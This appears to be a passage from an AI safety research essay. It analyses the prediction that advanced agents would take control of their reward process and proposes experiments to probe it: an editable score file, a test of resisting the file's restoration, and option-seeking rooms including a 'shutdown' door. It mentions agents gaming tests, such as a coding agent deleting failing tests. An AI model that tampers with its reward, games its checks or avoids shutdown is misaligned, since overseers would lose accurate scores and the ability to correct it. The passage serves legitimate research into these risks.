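Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted from six assumptions that an advanced agent would take control of the process that delivers its reward. An agent does this when it changes what the process reports. An agent that exploits a flawed test also gets reward without doing the intended task, but it leaves the scoring process alone, so its behaviour isn't evidence for the prediction.

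Rewarding only the final answer in the cups task is an example of a flawed test, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. Sin and colleagues found that training on this reward made their models less accurate, on average, than before training. A model that guesses doesn't interfere with the scoring process, but it would take control of that process if it rewrote the stored answer to match its guess.

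Exploiting a test does not require any idea of where reward comes from. As Turner argued, reward can strengthen a habit without the agent wanting reward, and guessing can be such a habit. Even a coding agent that deletes a failing test may only be repeating something that worked in training. An experiment could separate the possible motives by giving an agent a programming task and a score file that it is able to edit:

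| What the agent knows | Wants recorded reward | Wants a working program | Has a habit of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade comes from the file | Edits | Does not edit | Edits |
| The grade comes from a fresh test elsewhere | Does not edit | Does not edit | Edits |
| Either could be true, and a harmless trial would show which | Runs the trial | Does not need the trial | Edits |

The last row tests whether an uncertain agent will experiment, as Cohen and colleagues' argument assumes. Editing the file once would not show that an agent wanted lasting control. To test that, the researchers would have to tell the agent that they will restore the file later and see whether it gives up some reward to stop them.

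The exploration experiments above cannot provide this evidence because they give the agent no way to change its score. *ExplorationBench*, for instance, tests each system in a separate copy of the conversation with its tools switched off.

### A study that varies what the agent knows

None of these experiments both varies an agent's uncertainty about the dynamics and measures whether it seeks options. *ExplorationBench* and *AdaExploreBench* vary how much the agent knows, but they measure accuracy, and neither includes a choice that permanently removes other choices. Turner and Tadepalli compared algorithms that explore to different degrees in Montezuma's Revenge, but they reasoned from published scores.

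The two-button room could be the basis of such a study. An agent chooses between a dead end with one known outcome and a room with two buttons, where it can press only once. The researchers redraw the three rewards for every trial and vary what they tell the agent about the buttons. With independent uniform rewards, a Bayes-optimal agent would choose the room this often:

| What the agent knows | Share of trials in which it chooses the room |
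|---|---|
| Which button is which | 67% |
| Which button is probably which, with 80% confidence | 60% |
| Nothing, and it cannot find out | 50% |
| Nothing, but it can look behind the panel for free | 67% |

An agent that plans for the worst case would choose the room in only 33 per cent of trials if it could not find out which button was which. About 140 trials per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 67 per cent from 50 per cent, and about 390 to distinguish 60 per cent from 50 per cent.

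The researchers should also subtract some reward when the agent looks behind the panel. If the outcomes are worth 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent is already in the room, looking raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.9 before the penalty. It should therefore look if the penalty is less than 0.3, but not look at all if the two outcomes are worth the same. This would test whether the agent explores when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, which experiments without a penalty cannot test.

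The results would be hard to interpret without a separate measure of the agent's beliefs. The researchers could ask the agent to state its beliefs before it acts, as Sin and colleagues did, or infer them from bets. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts consistently with its own model of the world, their method recovers that model even where it is wrong. With a measure of beliefs, the researchers could distinguish an agent that avoids the room because it does not understand the buttons from one that understands them but fails to act on what it knows.

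A language model may avoid a door marked "shutdown" because of what it has read about shutdown, rather than because the door removes options. The researchers should therefore repeat each condition with meaningless labels. They should also make some choices permanent across attempts, to test whether an agent trained on tasks that always restart can recognise a loss it cannot undo.
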